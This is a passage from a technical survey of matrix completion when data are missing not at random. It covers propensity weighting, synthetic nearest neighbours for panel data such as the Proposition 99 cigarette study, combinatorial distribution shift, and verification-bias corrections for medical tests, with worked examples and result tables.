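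On the Coat data, which have random ratings to test on, the benefit almost disappears. The mask weights changed the error of probabilistic factorization from 1.000 to 0.999. Of the six methods, they clearly helped softImpute, made almost no difference to three and made two worse. The logistic weights, which had lowered the error on Coat for Schnabel and colleagues, raised it for five of the six methods here. Even without weights, probabilistic factorization had a lower error than the 1.093 that Schnabel and colleagues reported with logistic weights, so on Coat the choice and tuning of the rating model seem to matter more than the weights.

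The choice of error measure also matters. On Coat, the logistic weights reduced the mean absolute error of probabilistic factorization from 0.760 to 0.743, and the naive Bayes weights reduced it to 0.740, while the mask weights left it at 0.759.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (2019), one reviewer objected that the submitted version's test set was itself a biased sample, and did not find the improvements on real data significant. The final version uses random ratings as the test set for Coat, which answers the first objection for that data set. MovieLens has no random ratings, so the same test isn't possible there.

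Simulations with known propensities show that more accurate propensity estimates do not always lead to better predictions. In one simulation, naive Bayes estimated the propensities with an average squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.052 for the mask method. Yet the naive Bayes weights raised the error of probabilistic factorization from 0.326 without weights to 0.363, while the mask weights lowered it to 0.299. With softImpute, both sets of weights made predictions worse.

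### Propensities that depend on the entry's own value

Ma and Chen assume that the propensities have a simple structure without explaining where it comes from. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021), in *Matrix Completion with Data-Dependent Missingness Probabilities*, derive the structure from the ratings. They assume that each entry has a true value μ between −1 and 1, that the table of true values has low rank, and that the propensity of an entry is *f*(μ) for some unknown function *f*. For instance, if people are more likely to rate films they like, *f* rises with μ.

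The analyst sees the true value plus noise that averages zero. A person's true value for a film might be 0.5, but on a bad day she might give a rating equivalent to 0.2. In this model, the propensity depends on the 0.5, not the 0.2.

The argument that the propensities are nearly low-rank goes as follows:

1. A low-rank table with bounded entries is close to a block table. People with similar traits have similar rows and films with similar traits have similar columns, so sorting both into enough groups leaves the true values almost constant within each block.
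2. Applying *f* to a block table gives another block table, with at most as many blocks. The same is true of multiplying each value by its propensity.
3. If *f* has no jumps or arbitrarily steep stretches, values that are almost equal have propensities that are almost equal, so the real table of propensities stays close to the block version.
4. A table with few blocks has low rank, so the table of propensities is nearly low-rank.

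"Nearly" is necessary because *f* can raise the exact rank. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee use *f*(μ) = 0.5μ² + 0.3 in their simulations. If the true values have rank 4, the propensities can have rank 11, which is still very small for a 500 × 500 table.

The estimator recovers an entry's true value as a ratio of two averages. The analyst first fills every blank in the ratings with a zero. An entry with true value μ then averages μ*f*(μ), because it holds a reading that averages μ with probability *f*(μ) and a zero otherwise. The corresponding entry of the mask averages *f*(μ). Dividing the first average by the second gives μ.

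The analyst has only one draw of each entry, so has to estimate the averages by smoothing. The method takes the singular value decomposition of the zero-filled table and discards every component whose singular value is below about twice the square root of the table's longer side, since noise alone can produce components of that size. It does the same to the mask, then divides the smoothed ratings by the smoothed mask, entry by entry. The threshold's only constant has a recommended default, so it needs no tuning.

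If every true value in a block is 0.8, the propensity there is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.3 = 0.62. The zero-filled ratings in the block then average 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.496 and the mask averages 0.62, so their ratio is 0.496/0.62 = 0.8, the true value. If the true values across the whole table are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 46.7% of the entries are observed. A method that assumed equal propensities would divide every block's zero-filled average by 0.467, giving estimates of 1.06 for this block and 0.14 for a block with true values of 0.2.

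The average squared errors below come from simulations with 500 × 500 tables and noiseless readings. Guessing zero everywhere would give an error of about 0.333.

| Method | Rank 4 | Rank 6 | Rank 8 | Rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ratings divided by smoothed mask | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Same smoothing, equal propensities assumed | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.062 |

The method needs a large table. For a 100 × 100 table of rank 7, its error was 0.123.

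Without noise, though, Candès and Recht's nuclear norm method works better, and it doesn't estimate the propensities. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee tried it with one added requirement, that all entries lie between −1 and 1, and it recovered the 100 × 100 table almost perfectly despite the uneven mask. On a 500 × 500 table, it took two and a half hours, while the smoothing method took less than a second. It also did much worse with noisy readings, because it has to match them exactly. When each reading was a 0 or a 1 and the true value was the chance of a 1, its error was 0.112, compared with 0.017 for the smoothing method.

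An analyst who has estimated the true values can estimate *f* by grouping entries with similar estimated values and calculating the share of each group that was observed. A flat curve would suggest that the gaps are MCAR. For FilmTrust, a set of 35,497 film ratings, the estimated curve mostly rises with the value but dips at the top. For Jester, in which 73,421 people rated up to 100 jokes, the curve is an upside-down U, so people were most likely to rate jokes they found middling. LaunchCast's listeners had reported the opposite, saying they were least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee call the Jester curve mysterious and say they don't know what caused the gaps. They do not test how accurate the completed tables are for FilmTrust or Jester.

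### When people select on the reading

The ratio works only if selection depends on the true value. Suppose that in some block the readings are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every true value is 0. People report a +1 with probability 0.8 and a −1 with probability 0.2. The averages over the block are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero-filled readings:}&\quad 0.5\times0.8\times(+1)+0.5\times0.2\times(-1)=0.3,\\
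\text{mask:}&\quad 0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5,
\end{aligned}
$$

and their ratio is 0.6 instead of 0. A larger table would only bring the estimate closer to 0.6. The weights of Ma and Chen fail in the same way. Nothing in the mask distinguishes the entries in this block, so they all get a propensity of 0.5, and equal weights leave the average observed reading at 0.6. Weighting would work if the analyst knew the 0.8 and the 0.2, because 0.4/0.8 − 0.1/0.2 is 0.

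This is not unusual, because "noise" in a low-rank model means everything that the shared traits fail to explain. If a rock fan loves a particular song because it was playing when she met her husband, the model treats her extra enthusiasm for it as noise. If she then rates the song because she loves it, she is selecting on the reading. LaunchCast listeners told Marlin and colleagues that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. They presumably meant their whole opinion, not just the part they shared with similar listeners.

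We can therefore learn from the mask that rock fans tend to rate rock songs, but not that each fan tends to rate the rock songs she likes. How much bias the mask methods can remove depends on how much of the selection is of the first kind. Saito's results on Yahoo are not encouraging, since propensities based on simple counts from the mask gave almost none of the improvement that random ratings gave. A low nuclear norm model uses much more of the information in the mask than those counts, but Ma and Chen did not test theirs on Yahoo's random songs.

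### Comparing observed ratings in pairs

*Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (A, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an entry with reading *x* is observed with probability *a_ui*π(*x*). The function π is the same for the whole table and can have any shape, so people may be ten times as likely to report a high rating as a low one. The *a_ui* can differ freely from entry to entry, to allow for things like popularity. The method estimates neither π nor the *a_ui*.

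Instead, it gives each entry a preference score θ and assumes that the scores form a low-rank table. It also assumes that the probability of a reading *x* is proportional to exp(*x*θ + *h*(*x*)) for some unknown function *h*, so higher scores make higher readings more likely.

Now take two entries that are both on record, with readings *x*₁ and *x*₂. Given that these two values turned up, how likely is it that they turned up this way round, rather than with *x*₂ at the first entry and *x*₁ at the second? Leaving out the normalizing constants, which cancel too, the odds are

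$$
\frac{a_1\,\pi(x_1)\,e^{x_1\theta_1+h(x_1)}\;\cdot\;a_2\,\pi(x_2)\,e^{x_2\theta_2+h(x_2)}}{a_1\,\pi(x_2)\,e^{x_2\theta_1+h(x_2)}\;\cdot\;a_2\,\pi(x_1)\,e^{x_1\theta_2+h(x_1)}}
=e^{(x_1-x_2)(\theta_1-\theta_2)}.
$$

Each unknown part of the selection process appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels and only the scores remain. The method picks the scores that make the observed arrangements most probable over many pairs, while penalizing a high nuclear norm.

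In the block where the ratio gave 0.6, a reading was equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose a second block has the same selection, but a reading there is +1 with probability 0.8. For a pair with one entry from each block, the chance of observing +1 in the first and −1 in the second is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, and the chance of observing the reverse is 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064. When the two observed readings differ, the odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the +1 is in the second block. This is exactly the true odds ratio, since the odds of a +1 are 4 to 1 in the second block and even in the first. The comparison recovers it even though +1s make up 80% of the recorded readings in the first block and 94% in the second.

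The drawback is that the overall level of the scores is lost. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, so the data cannot determine the constant. For songs that a listener either loves or dislikes, such a shift multiplies the odds of loving each song by the same factor. The hypothetical listener's two worlds differ in this way, with the odds that she loved a song at 20 to 80 in one and about 71 to 29, ten times as high, in the other. A and colleagues choose the constant that gives the lowest nuclear norm, but this is a convention and doesn't indicate how much people like the songs on average. They point out that a recommender doesn't need the level, because the shift doesn't change the order of the entries.

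The cancellation also requires π to be the same for both entries. The method compares two ratings by the same person and also two people's ratings of the same film. If some people mostly rate films they like and others mostly rate films they dislike, the first kind of comparison still works, but the second does not.

An earlier version by Li and colleagues compared every observed entry with every other, while A and colleagues compare entries only within a row or a column. On simulated 200 × 200 tables of yes-or-no readings, this cut the time from 256 seconds to about 2 and raised the typical error by only 1%. On 400 × 400 tables where the chance of observing a reading depended on its value, the typical error was 0.71, compared with 0.97 to 1.13 for six methods that do not allow for this dependence. Guessing zero for every score would give an error of about 1.

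For real data, the researchers used a newer set of MovieLens ratings from 854 people on the 1,000 most popular films, counting four stars or more as a like. They also used 159,186 US Senate votes from 2009 to 2014. A vote in line with the Republican position was a 1, and an entry was missing if the senator was absent or abstained. They held back a fifth of the observed entries and measured where the held-back 1s ranked in the predicted order. A score of 0% means the top of the list, and random order scores 50%. The inverse weighting method in the table is by Mao and colleagues. Like Ma and Chen's method, it estimates propensities from a low-rank model of the mask.

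| Data and method | Order within a row | Order within a column | Order over the whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, pairwise comparison | 29.86% | 32.93% | 26.71% |
| MovieLens, softImpute | 30.30% | 37.59% | 31.10% |
| MovieLens, inverse weighting | 31.21% | 38.59% | 32.05% |
| Senate, pairwise comparison | 34.21% | 19.69% | 16.85% |
| Senate, softImpute | 35.47% | 21.08% | 17.92% |
| Senate, inverse weighting | 35.38% | 21.07% | 17.91% |

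The pairwise method had the best score in every column on both data sets. Its clearest gains on MovieLens were in deciding which people would like a given film. A film service more often needs to decide which films a given person would like, and on that task the gain over softImpute was less than half a percentage point. The held-back entries come from the same biased record, so these scores can't confirm the method's main advantage, that its ranking should also hold for entries that were never observed.

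### Treating the gaps as evidence of taste

The remaining approach uses the selection to improve the predictions. If people's tastes affect which films they rate, the list of films someone has rated contains information about those tastes. SVD++, one of the methods in Ma and Chen's table, already uses this information in a simple way.

In *Exploiting Observation Bias to Improve Matrix Completion* (2023), Jedra, Mann and colleagues assume that the same hidden traits determine the propensities and the outcomes. Their algorithm uses the mask to find people and items with similar traits, then predicts a missing outcome from the observed outcomes of similar pairs. They tested it on more than a million interactions with Glance, a service that shows news and entertainment on phone lock screens, where the outcome was how long someone spent on an item. The algorithm's squared error was 28 times smaller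 than that of a standard matrix completion method. The data are not public. Glance is also a favourable case for the method, because its software chooses what to show people, so the mask closely reflects the company's estimates of their tastes.

In their October 2026 model, Chen and colleagues let the two sets of traits overlap without being identical. A film's camerawork may affect its ratings but not who watches it, while its absence from a streaming service affects who watches it but not how much they like it. Other traits, such as a taste for horror, affect both. The model uses one low-rank table for the ratings and another, passed through a logistic function as in Ma and Chen's method, for the mask. Both tables draw on the same traits, with one list per person and one per film. Fitting minimizes a weighted sum of the squared error on the observed ratings and the misfit to the mask, so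 the mask can change the estimate of someone's taste.

This approach does not divide by propensities, which Chen and colleagues see as an important advantage when few entries are observed and most propensities are close to zero. Mao and colleagues dealt with such propensities by raising the smallest estimates, but that makes the model of the mask deliberately wrong, and it is hard to know how much to raise them.

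In simulations, the joint model did better the more traits the two tables shared, and when they shared none it did no better than fitting each table separately. But shared traits reduce the number of unknowns by at most a constant fraction, so the error does not shrink any faster as the tables grow than it does with separate fitting.

The model lets the chance of observing a rating depend on its true value, but the theory assumes the noise in the ratings is independent of the mask. The theory therefore doesn't cover the rock fan who rates a song because of a private attachment to it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a version with random traits could relax this assumption, but they have not developed one.

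They tested the model on MovieLens 100K after removing films with fewer than ten ratings, which left 1,152 films and about 9% of the entries observed. Cross-validation chose eight traits for the ratings and ten for the mask. The ratings and the mask shared six user traits and all eight film traits behind the ratings. To keep the mask from revealing which ratings were in the test set, they hid its entries for all the test ratings and for a random fifth of the blanks.

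On all five test sets, the joint model's typical error was more than 0.02 stars lower than any competing method's. Inverse weighting did slightly worse than softImpute, which ignores the mask. This fits Ma and Chen's earlier results, in which their weights improved several methods on MovieLens but not softImpute. The hidden traits also predicted users' age and gender better than traits estimated from the ratings alone, so the mask contains information about users.

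Chen and colleagues describe the task as predicting ratings for films that users have never seen, but they again test on ratings that users volunteered. The joint low-rank model of Hernández-Lobato and colleagues also did best on volunteered ratings, but not on Yahoo's randomly selected songs.

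## Panel data with blocks that are never observed

Every weighting method described so far, including those that estimate propensities from the mask, requires each entry to have some chance of being observed. In economics, whole blocks of a table can have no chance of being observed. Panel data follow the same regions, firms or people over many periods, and economists use them to estimate the effects of policies. For example, California introduced Proposition 99, a large anti-smoking programme, in 1988. To measure its effect on cigarette sales, an analyst needs to know how many cigarettes Californians would have bought in the 1990s without the programme, which nobody can observe.

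| Cigarette sales without an anti-smoking programme | 1970 to 1988 | 1989 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 comparison states | Observed | Observed |
| California | Observed | Never observed |

The missing entries form blocks, because a programme that makes one year's sales unobservable does the same for the following years. Governments choose policies partly for their expected results, so the entries are usually missing not at random (MNAR). The missing block contains no observations to weight, so an analyst has to rely on the structure of the table.

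### The block fill-in rule

Put the untreated regions in the top rows and the early years in the left-hand columns, so that the table splits into four blocks:

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{11}&A_{12}\\A_{21}&A_{22}\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The analyst has the corner *A*₁₁ and the two sides, *A*₁₂ and *A*₂₁, and wants the missing corner *A*₂₂. Suppose *A*₁₁ has the same rank as the whole table. Then the top rows contain as many independent rows as the whole table, so every bottom row is a weighted sum of top rows. Let *B* be the matrix of these weights. Then *A*₂₁ = *BA*₁₁ and *A*₂₂ = *BA*₁₂. By the same argument, every later column is a weighted sum of early columns, so *A*₁₂ = *A*₁₁*C* for some matrix *C*.

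If *A*₁₁ has an inverse, *B* is *A*₂₁*A*₁₁⁻¹ and the missing corner is *A*₂₁*A*₁₁⁻¹*A*₁₂. But a block of 38 states and 19 years is not even square, so it has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse *A*₁₁⁺ takes its place. To compute it, one splits *A*₁₁ into simple patterns by the singular value decomposition, inverts each nonzero singular value, and leaves the zeros alone. The result satisfies *A*₁₁*A*₁₁⁺*A*₁₁ = *A*₁₁, which is all the rule needs:

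$$
A_{21}A_{11}^{+}A_{12}=BA_{11}A_{11}^{+}A_{11}C=BA_{11}C=BA_{12}=A_{22}.
$$

For symmetric tables, such as the distances between objects, this is the Nyström method. *Recovering Wasserstein Distance Matrices from Few Measurements* (2025) describes how to use it to complete a distance table from a small block of the table's columns.

The smallest example has two regions and two periods.

| | Before | After |
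|---|---|---|
| Region without the policy | 2 | 4 |
| Region with the policy | 3 | ? |

If the table has rank one, the rule gives 3 × ½ × 4 = 6. *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) derives such values from ratios. In a rank-one table, the ratio between two columns is the same in every row, so if the outcome doubled in one region, it would have doubled in the other.

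If the table may have rank two, the missing entry can be any number, since every value except 6 makes the two rows independent. The rule's condition fails because the corner *A*₁₁ is a single number here and can't have rank two. *Deterministic Conditions for Subspace Identifiability from Incomplete Sampling* (2014) notes more generally that a column of a rank-*r* table usually can't be completed from fewer than *r* entries.

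Economists often assume instead that both regions would have changed by the same amount. This assumption, called difference-in-differences, gives 5. The resulting table has rank two, with the special form that each entry is the sum of a level for the region and a level for the period. The same three observations therefore give 6 or 5, depending on which structure the analyst assumes.

### A trait that appears only in the missing corner

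The rank condition applies to the whole table, including the unobserved corner. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, give an example where it fails. Every entry in the three observed blocks is 1. The rows and columns of the missing corner share an extra trait of strength γ, which adds γ² only to the entries in that corner. With γ = 2, the missing entries are all 5, but the fill-in rule gives 1. The rule fits the observed blocks perfectly, and adding rows or columns of the same kind would not change its answer.

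In the cigarette table, the extra trait might be a fashion for exercise that spread only in California in the 1990s. It would not show up in California's earlier sales or in other states' later ones, so an analyst would credit the whole fall in smoking to Proposition 99.

An analyst can detect some failures of the condition from the observed blocks. If a recession in the 1990s hit the comparison states in a pattern unlike anything before 1989, their later columns would not be weighted sums of the early ones, and comparing *A*₁₁ with *A*₁₂ would show this. The analyst could also check whether California's early sales match any weighted sum of the other states' sales. But the table of ones passes both checks.

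### Synthetic nearest neighbours

Many masks don't split neatly into four blocks. The 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues introduced synthetic nearest neighbours (SNN), which in effect applies the fill-in rule to one missing entry at a time, using whatever complete block it can find around that entry. In the simpler form the group published in 2026, the steps are:

1. Choose anchor rows, which have a reading in the target column, and anchor columns, which have a reading in the target row. Every entry where an anchor row crosses an anchor column must also be on record.
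2. Take the singular value decomposition of this anchor block and keep only the largest components, since the small ones are mostly noise.
3. Regress the target row's readings in the anchor columns on the anchor rows' readings there, using the cleaned block. This gives a weight for each anchor row.
4. Apply those weights to the anchor rows' readings in the target column.
5. If the analyst knows the possible range of the answer, move any estimate outside it to the nearest limit.

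The 2021 version splits the anchor rows into several groups, makes an estimate from each and averages them.

Suppose two regions and a target region have these outcomes:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Region B | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Target | 90 | 80 | ? |

Weights of ¾ on region A and ¼ on region B reproduce the target's first two years exactly, so the estimate for year 3 is ¾ × 60 + ¼ × 100 = 70. An ordinary nearest-neighbour method would copy region A and get 60, or average the two regions and get 80. The weighted combination is the "synthetic" neighbour, and no single region has to resemble the target. The idea comes from synthetic controls, which economists used to build a "synthetic California" out of other states. SNN drops that method's standard requirement that the weights be nonnegative and sum to one.

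The cleaning in step 2 matters because the rule divides by the singular values of the anchor block. In the two-region table, misreading the 2 as 2.1 changes the answer from 6 to about 5.7. If the true reading were 0.2, the answer would be 60, and misreading it as 0.3 would change the answer to 40. In a larger block, components with small singular values magnify noise in the same way.

Finding a large complete block is a hard search problem in general, but some tables have an easily identified one. In panel data, the years before any policy took effect can serve as anchor columns. On a film service, the anchor columns could be famous films that nearly everyone has rated, or films that new users rate when they sign up. A sparse random table is much less likely to contain a suitable block. With five anchor rows and five anchor columns, 35 particular entries must be present. If 10% of the entries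 in a 1,000 × 1,000 table are observed at random, the expected number of such arrangements around a given blank is less than one billionth.

### What SNN assumes and guarantees

SNN does not use propensities, so they can be zero, and the presence of one entry can depend on the presence of another. But it relies on the untestable condition mentioned earlier, that the mask depends on the hidden traits but not on the noise. A state may adopt a programme because its sales are persistently high, as long as the traits account for that. If it adopts the programme because of a chance jump in sales in 1988, its last observed value will be too high on average, and the regression will fit the jump. The methods that estimate propensities from the mask have the same weakness.

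The method also needs a local version of the rank condition. The target row's traits must be a weighted sum of the anchor rows' traits, and the same must hold for the target column and the anchor columns. The nonzero singular values of the anchor block's matrix of true values must also be large and not too uneven.

Most theory for matrix completion bounds the average error over the table, which can hide large errors in particular places. The theorem for SNN bounds the error at a single entry. With *N* anchor rows, *N* anchor columns, an anchor block of rank *r* and a fixed noise level, Agarwal and colleagues prove in 2026 that with high probability the error is at most a constant times

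$$
\frac{r}{\sqrt N}+\frac{\sqrt r\,(\log N)^{1/4}}{N^{1/4}}.
$$

The bound contains no propensity, but its second term shrinks slowly. Halving that term takes at least sixteen times as many of both anchor rows and anchor columns. The bound improves to roughly 1/√*N* with *N* anchor rows and about *N*² anchor columns, though the researchers attribute the improvement to their method of proof, not to any real advantage of wide blocks.

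### Tests on simulated ratings and cigarette sales

In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues tested SNN on two simulated sets of ratings and on the cigarette data. Each simulation had 80 users, 80 films, five hidden traits and no noise. In the first, users mostly rated films they loved or hated, but every rating had some chance of appearing. In the second, everyone rated 30 core films and otherwise rated only films in their favourite genre, so each rating's chance of appearing was either 0 or 1.

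For the cigarette test, they used the 38 comparison states, whose sales without a programme are known for all 31 years. They pretended that some of these states had adopted a programme in 1989 and hid those states' later sales. Each state's chance of being chosen was 10%, 30% or 50%, and was highest for states whose sales had fallen most. The table gives root-mean-squared errors, in stars for the ratings and in packs per person for the sales.

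| Method | Ratings, positive propensities | Ratings, propensities of 0 or 1 | Cigarette sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNN | 0.08 | 0.20 | 10.3 |
| Max-norm | 0.05 | 0.29 | 99.9 |
| Max-norm, weights from the mask | 0.05 | 0.23 | 100 |
| Factorization with offsets (SVD) | 0.14 | 0.49 | 14.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.51 | 0.40 | 15.4 |
| softImpute | 1.03 | 1.50 | 101 |

SNN had the lowest error in two of the three tests and came close in the other. Max-norm, the method closest to it in error on ratings, did very poorly on the cigarette data. Ordinary nearest neighbours did much better on that data, which is less surprising given that Agarwal and colleagues describe it as essentially the difference-in-differences method.

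The simulation with zero propensities favoured SNN because every other film's traits were a weighted average of the core films' traits, which guaranteed that the core films contained the information SNN needs. Even so, SNN's lead over weighted max-norm was small compared with the variation between the ten runs. The cigarette test used real data, but each hidden entry had at least a 50% chance of staying visible, so the test covered entries that disappear in blocks but not entries with zero propensity.

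### Confidence intervals and rare policies

The 2026 version adds a confidence interval for each estimate. Its width depends on the noise in the target row, the target column and the anchor block, and the noise variance can differ from entry to entry. To estimate these variances, Agarwal and colleagues run SNN twice, once on the readings and once on their squares. An entry's noise variance is its average square minus the square of its average, so an average of 5 and an average square of 26 imply a variance of 1.

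In simulations with tables from 25 × 25 to 500 × 500, intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so at close to that rate. However, each table had only one missing entry, and the researchers gave the method the correct rank. These simulations test the formula for the interval, but not how well it works under selection or with a wrong rank.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared SNN with a method by Yan and Wainwright, designed for panels in which regions adopt a policy at different times and then keep it. On 500 × 500 tables with exactly that pattern, the two methods had almost the same error in one set of simulations, and SNN did slightly worse in the other. They recommend SNN for irregular masks and accept that a specialised method may do better when its pattern holds.

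Estimation is harder when there are several policies and few regions have tried the one of interest. Luo and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Matrix Completion under Multiple Treatments via Mixed Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, assume that a region's traits stay the same under every policy, so the weights that reproduce a region under one policy also reproduce it under another. To estimate a state's sales under a tax rise, an analyst still needs other states that raised taxes in the target year, but the weights can come from years in which all these states shared another policy.

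If each entry's policy is random, this can greatly increase the number of usable anchor blocks. Suppose one policy is four times as common as another, and the analyst needs two anchor rows and two anchor columns. For sparse tables, Luo and Zhang's formula gives (1 + 4³)² = 4,225 times as many expected blocks for the rarer policy.

Their simulations compare this mixed version with SNN restricted to one policy at a time. Each method's error is an average percentage of the true value, taken over only the entries that method could estimate.

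| How policies were assigned | Share of table under the policy | SNN, entries estimated | SNN, error | Mixed, entries estimated | Mixed, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 0.03% | 81% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| At random | 2.5% | 1.2% | 58% | 64% | 0.12% |
| At random | 5% | 11% | 52% | 99% | 0.07% |
| Depending on outcomes | 2.5% | 4.2% | 35% | 4.5% | 11% |
| Depending on outcomes | 4.6% | 23% | 38% | 54% | 12% |

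The gains are much smaller when assignment depends on the outcomes. With 2.5% of the table under the policy, the mixed version could estimate barely more entries than SNN, though its errors were lower. The comparison also understates what SNN can do, because the 2021 paper gives each combination of year and policy its own column, and SNN can already use anchor columns from different policies when run on a table in that form. The mixed version's main practical addition is to rescale the readings so that a policy with large outcomes doesn't dominate the regression.

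Luo and Zhang also applied their method to the states in the Proposition 99 study, some of which had a tobacco programme or higher cigarette taxes. The estimates for Kansas, Arizona and New Jersey stayed close to actual sales under the policy each state had. This supports the model for those policies, but no sales data exist to check the estimates for policies a state did not have.

### Combinations never seen together

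The same missing corner appears when a model must predict outcomes for new combinations of familiar things. A vision system may have seen every object and every background in training, but not every combination of them. The corner might also be a group of hard facts that nobody has checked. Simchowitz and colleagues call the general problem combinatorial distribution shift. In their setup, an input has two parts, *x* and *y*, with hidden traits *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*), and the expected outcome is the sum of the products of matching traits. The training data cover three blocks of combinations, and the model must predict the fourth.

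They replace the rank condition with one about the strength of the traits. Write 𝔼₁ for an average over the values of *x* in the fully covered corner, and 𝔼₂ for an average over the values of *x* in the missing corner. For some constant κ, every combination of traits *v* must satisfy

$$
\mathbb{E}_2\big[(v^{\top}f(x))^2\big]\le\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_1\big[(v^{\top}f(x))^2\big],
$$

and the same must hold for *y* and *g*. A trait may be up to κ times as strong in the missing corner, by this measure, but it can't be absent from the covered one. The table of ones and fives breaks the condition for every κ.

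Earlier results for MNAR tables required an exact low rank or a sharp drop from the strong traits to the negligible ones. In real data, the strengths usually decline gradually. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore allow infinitely many traits and assume that the strength of the *i*-th strongest is at most a constant times *i*^−(1+γ). Here γ is the rate of decline, not the strength of the extra trait in their earlier example. They also cover exponential decline, which is easier.

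The obvious method is to fit a model with *r* traits to all the training data at once. Part of the error bound does not shrink with more data and is proportional to *r*^(6−2γ), so adding traits reduces this part only if γ is above 3. Doubling the number of traits divides it by four when γ = 4 but multiplies it by sixteen when γ = 1. The theorem also requires that the weakest fitted trait not be too weak, a condition the researchers could not guarantee in general.

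They show that a model can fit the training data perfectly and still get the missing entries wrong, even when the strength condition holds. Suppose every entry in the table is 1, including the missing ones. A model with two traits can use the first to predict 1 everywhere and make the second nonzero only for the rows and columns of the missing corner. It then makes no training errors but can predict 2 for every entry in the corner.

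Their solution is to train in two stages:

1. Fit a model with many more traits than needed.
2. Measure how strong its traits are in the fully covered corner, using combinations of *x* and *y* for which no outcomes are necessary.
3. Keep the strongest traits, cutting the list at a point where the strength falls by a large enough proportion.
4. Fit a smaller model to the training outcomes, with a penalty for departing from the reduced model in the covered corner.

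In the example, the second trait has no strength in the covered corner, so step 3 removes it and the final model predicts 1. The cut depends on the proportional drop in strength from one trait to the next because absolute differences become tiny among weak traits. If each trait is half as strong as the one before, the proportional drop is always one half. To justify this cut, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a new bound on how much noise can change a low-rank approximation when only the proportional drop is large.

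With enough data, the remaining error bound is proportional to *r*^(−2γ), where *r* is now the largest number of traits the analyst allows. The bound shrinks as *r* grows for any γ above zero, and with γ = 1, doubling *r* divides it by four. But the guarantee still depends on the strength condition, which the analyst cannot confirm from the training data. The two-stage method would also predict 1 for the missing entries in the table where they are all 5.

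## Medical tests verified mostly when positive

In the cigarette table, nobody could observe any entry in the missing block. Studies of medical tests usually have some observations of every kind, but far more of some kinds than others. To measure how accurate a test is, researchers compare its results with a definitive examination, the gold standard, such as a biopsy or surgery. Doctors order this examination for many of the patients who test positive, but for fewer of those who test negative. Many patients therefore have no confirmed diagnosis, and accuracy figures based only on the verified patients are usually wrong. Statisticians call this error verification bias.

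Two figures usually describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

Doctors often have good reasons not to verify a negative result. One is cost. *Correction of Verification Bias using Log-Linear Models*, by Rochani, Samawi and colleagues (2015), puts the price of a blood test for prostate cancer at $60 to $80 and the price of a biopsy at $1,600 to $1,800. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), gives other reasons. When doctors use a PET scan to look for cancer that has spread, they can biopsy only the spots that light up, so after a clear scan they have nothing to biopsy. Angiography, the definitive test for a blood clot in the lungs, can cause serious complications, and doctors now consider it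 unethical for patients at low risk.

### A liver scan with 306 missing diagnoses

Statisticians often illustrate the problem with data from Drum and Christacopoulos (1972), *Hepatic Scintigraphy in Clinical Decision Making*. In that study, 650 patients had a liver scan, and 344 of them also had a definitive diagnosis.

| | Diseased | Not diseased | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 231 | 32 | 166 | 429 |
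| Negative scan | 27 | 54 | 140 | 221 |
| Total | 258 | 86 | 306 | 650 |

Doctors verified 61% of the positive scans but only 37% of the negative ones. Leaving out the 306 unverified patients gives a naive sensitivity of 231/258 = 0.895 and a naive specificity of 54/86 = 0.628. Altman and Bland (1994) used these same figures in *Diagnostic tests 1* to explain the two terms to readers of the *British Medical Journal*.

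Positive scans are over-represented among verified patients, both diseased and healthy. So if only the scan result affects who gets verified, the naive sensitivity will be too high and the naive specificity too low.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983 Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that uses the scan results of all 650 patients:

1. Find the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for each scan result. This is 231/263 = 0.878 for positive scans and 27/81 = 0.333 for negative ones.
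2. Apply each share to everyone with that result. This gives 0.878 × 429 = 376.8 diseased patients with positive scans and 0.333 × 221 = 73.7 with negative scans.
3. Count the remaining patients as healthy, which gives 52.2 with positive scans and 147.3 with negative scans.
4. Calculate the sensitivity and specificity from the completed table:

$$
\text{sensitivity}=\frac{376.8}{376.8+73.7}=0.836,\qquad
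\text{specificity}=\frac{147.3}{147.3+52.2}=0.738.
$$

The Begg and Greenes correction is the same as inverse propensity scoring with propensities estimated from the scan result. Each verified positive stands for 429/263 = 1.63 patients and each verified negative for 221/81 = 2.73. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, got identical estimates from the two methods. The 95% confidence interval for the Begg and Greenes sensitivity is 0.788 to 0.884.

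The correction can be much larger. Arifin and Yusof also analysed a study in which 900 women had their breasts examined by shining light through them, but only 88 had a biopsy. The correction lowered the sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.292, with an interval from 0.134 to 0.449. Alonzo gives a similar example in *Verification Bias* (2014) for stress echocardiography, a heart test. Doctors verified 62.5% of the positives but only 6.9% of the negatives, and the correction cut the sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%.

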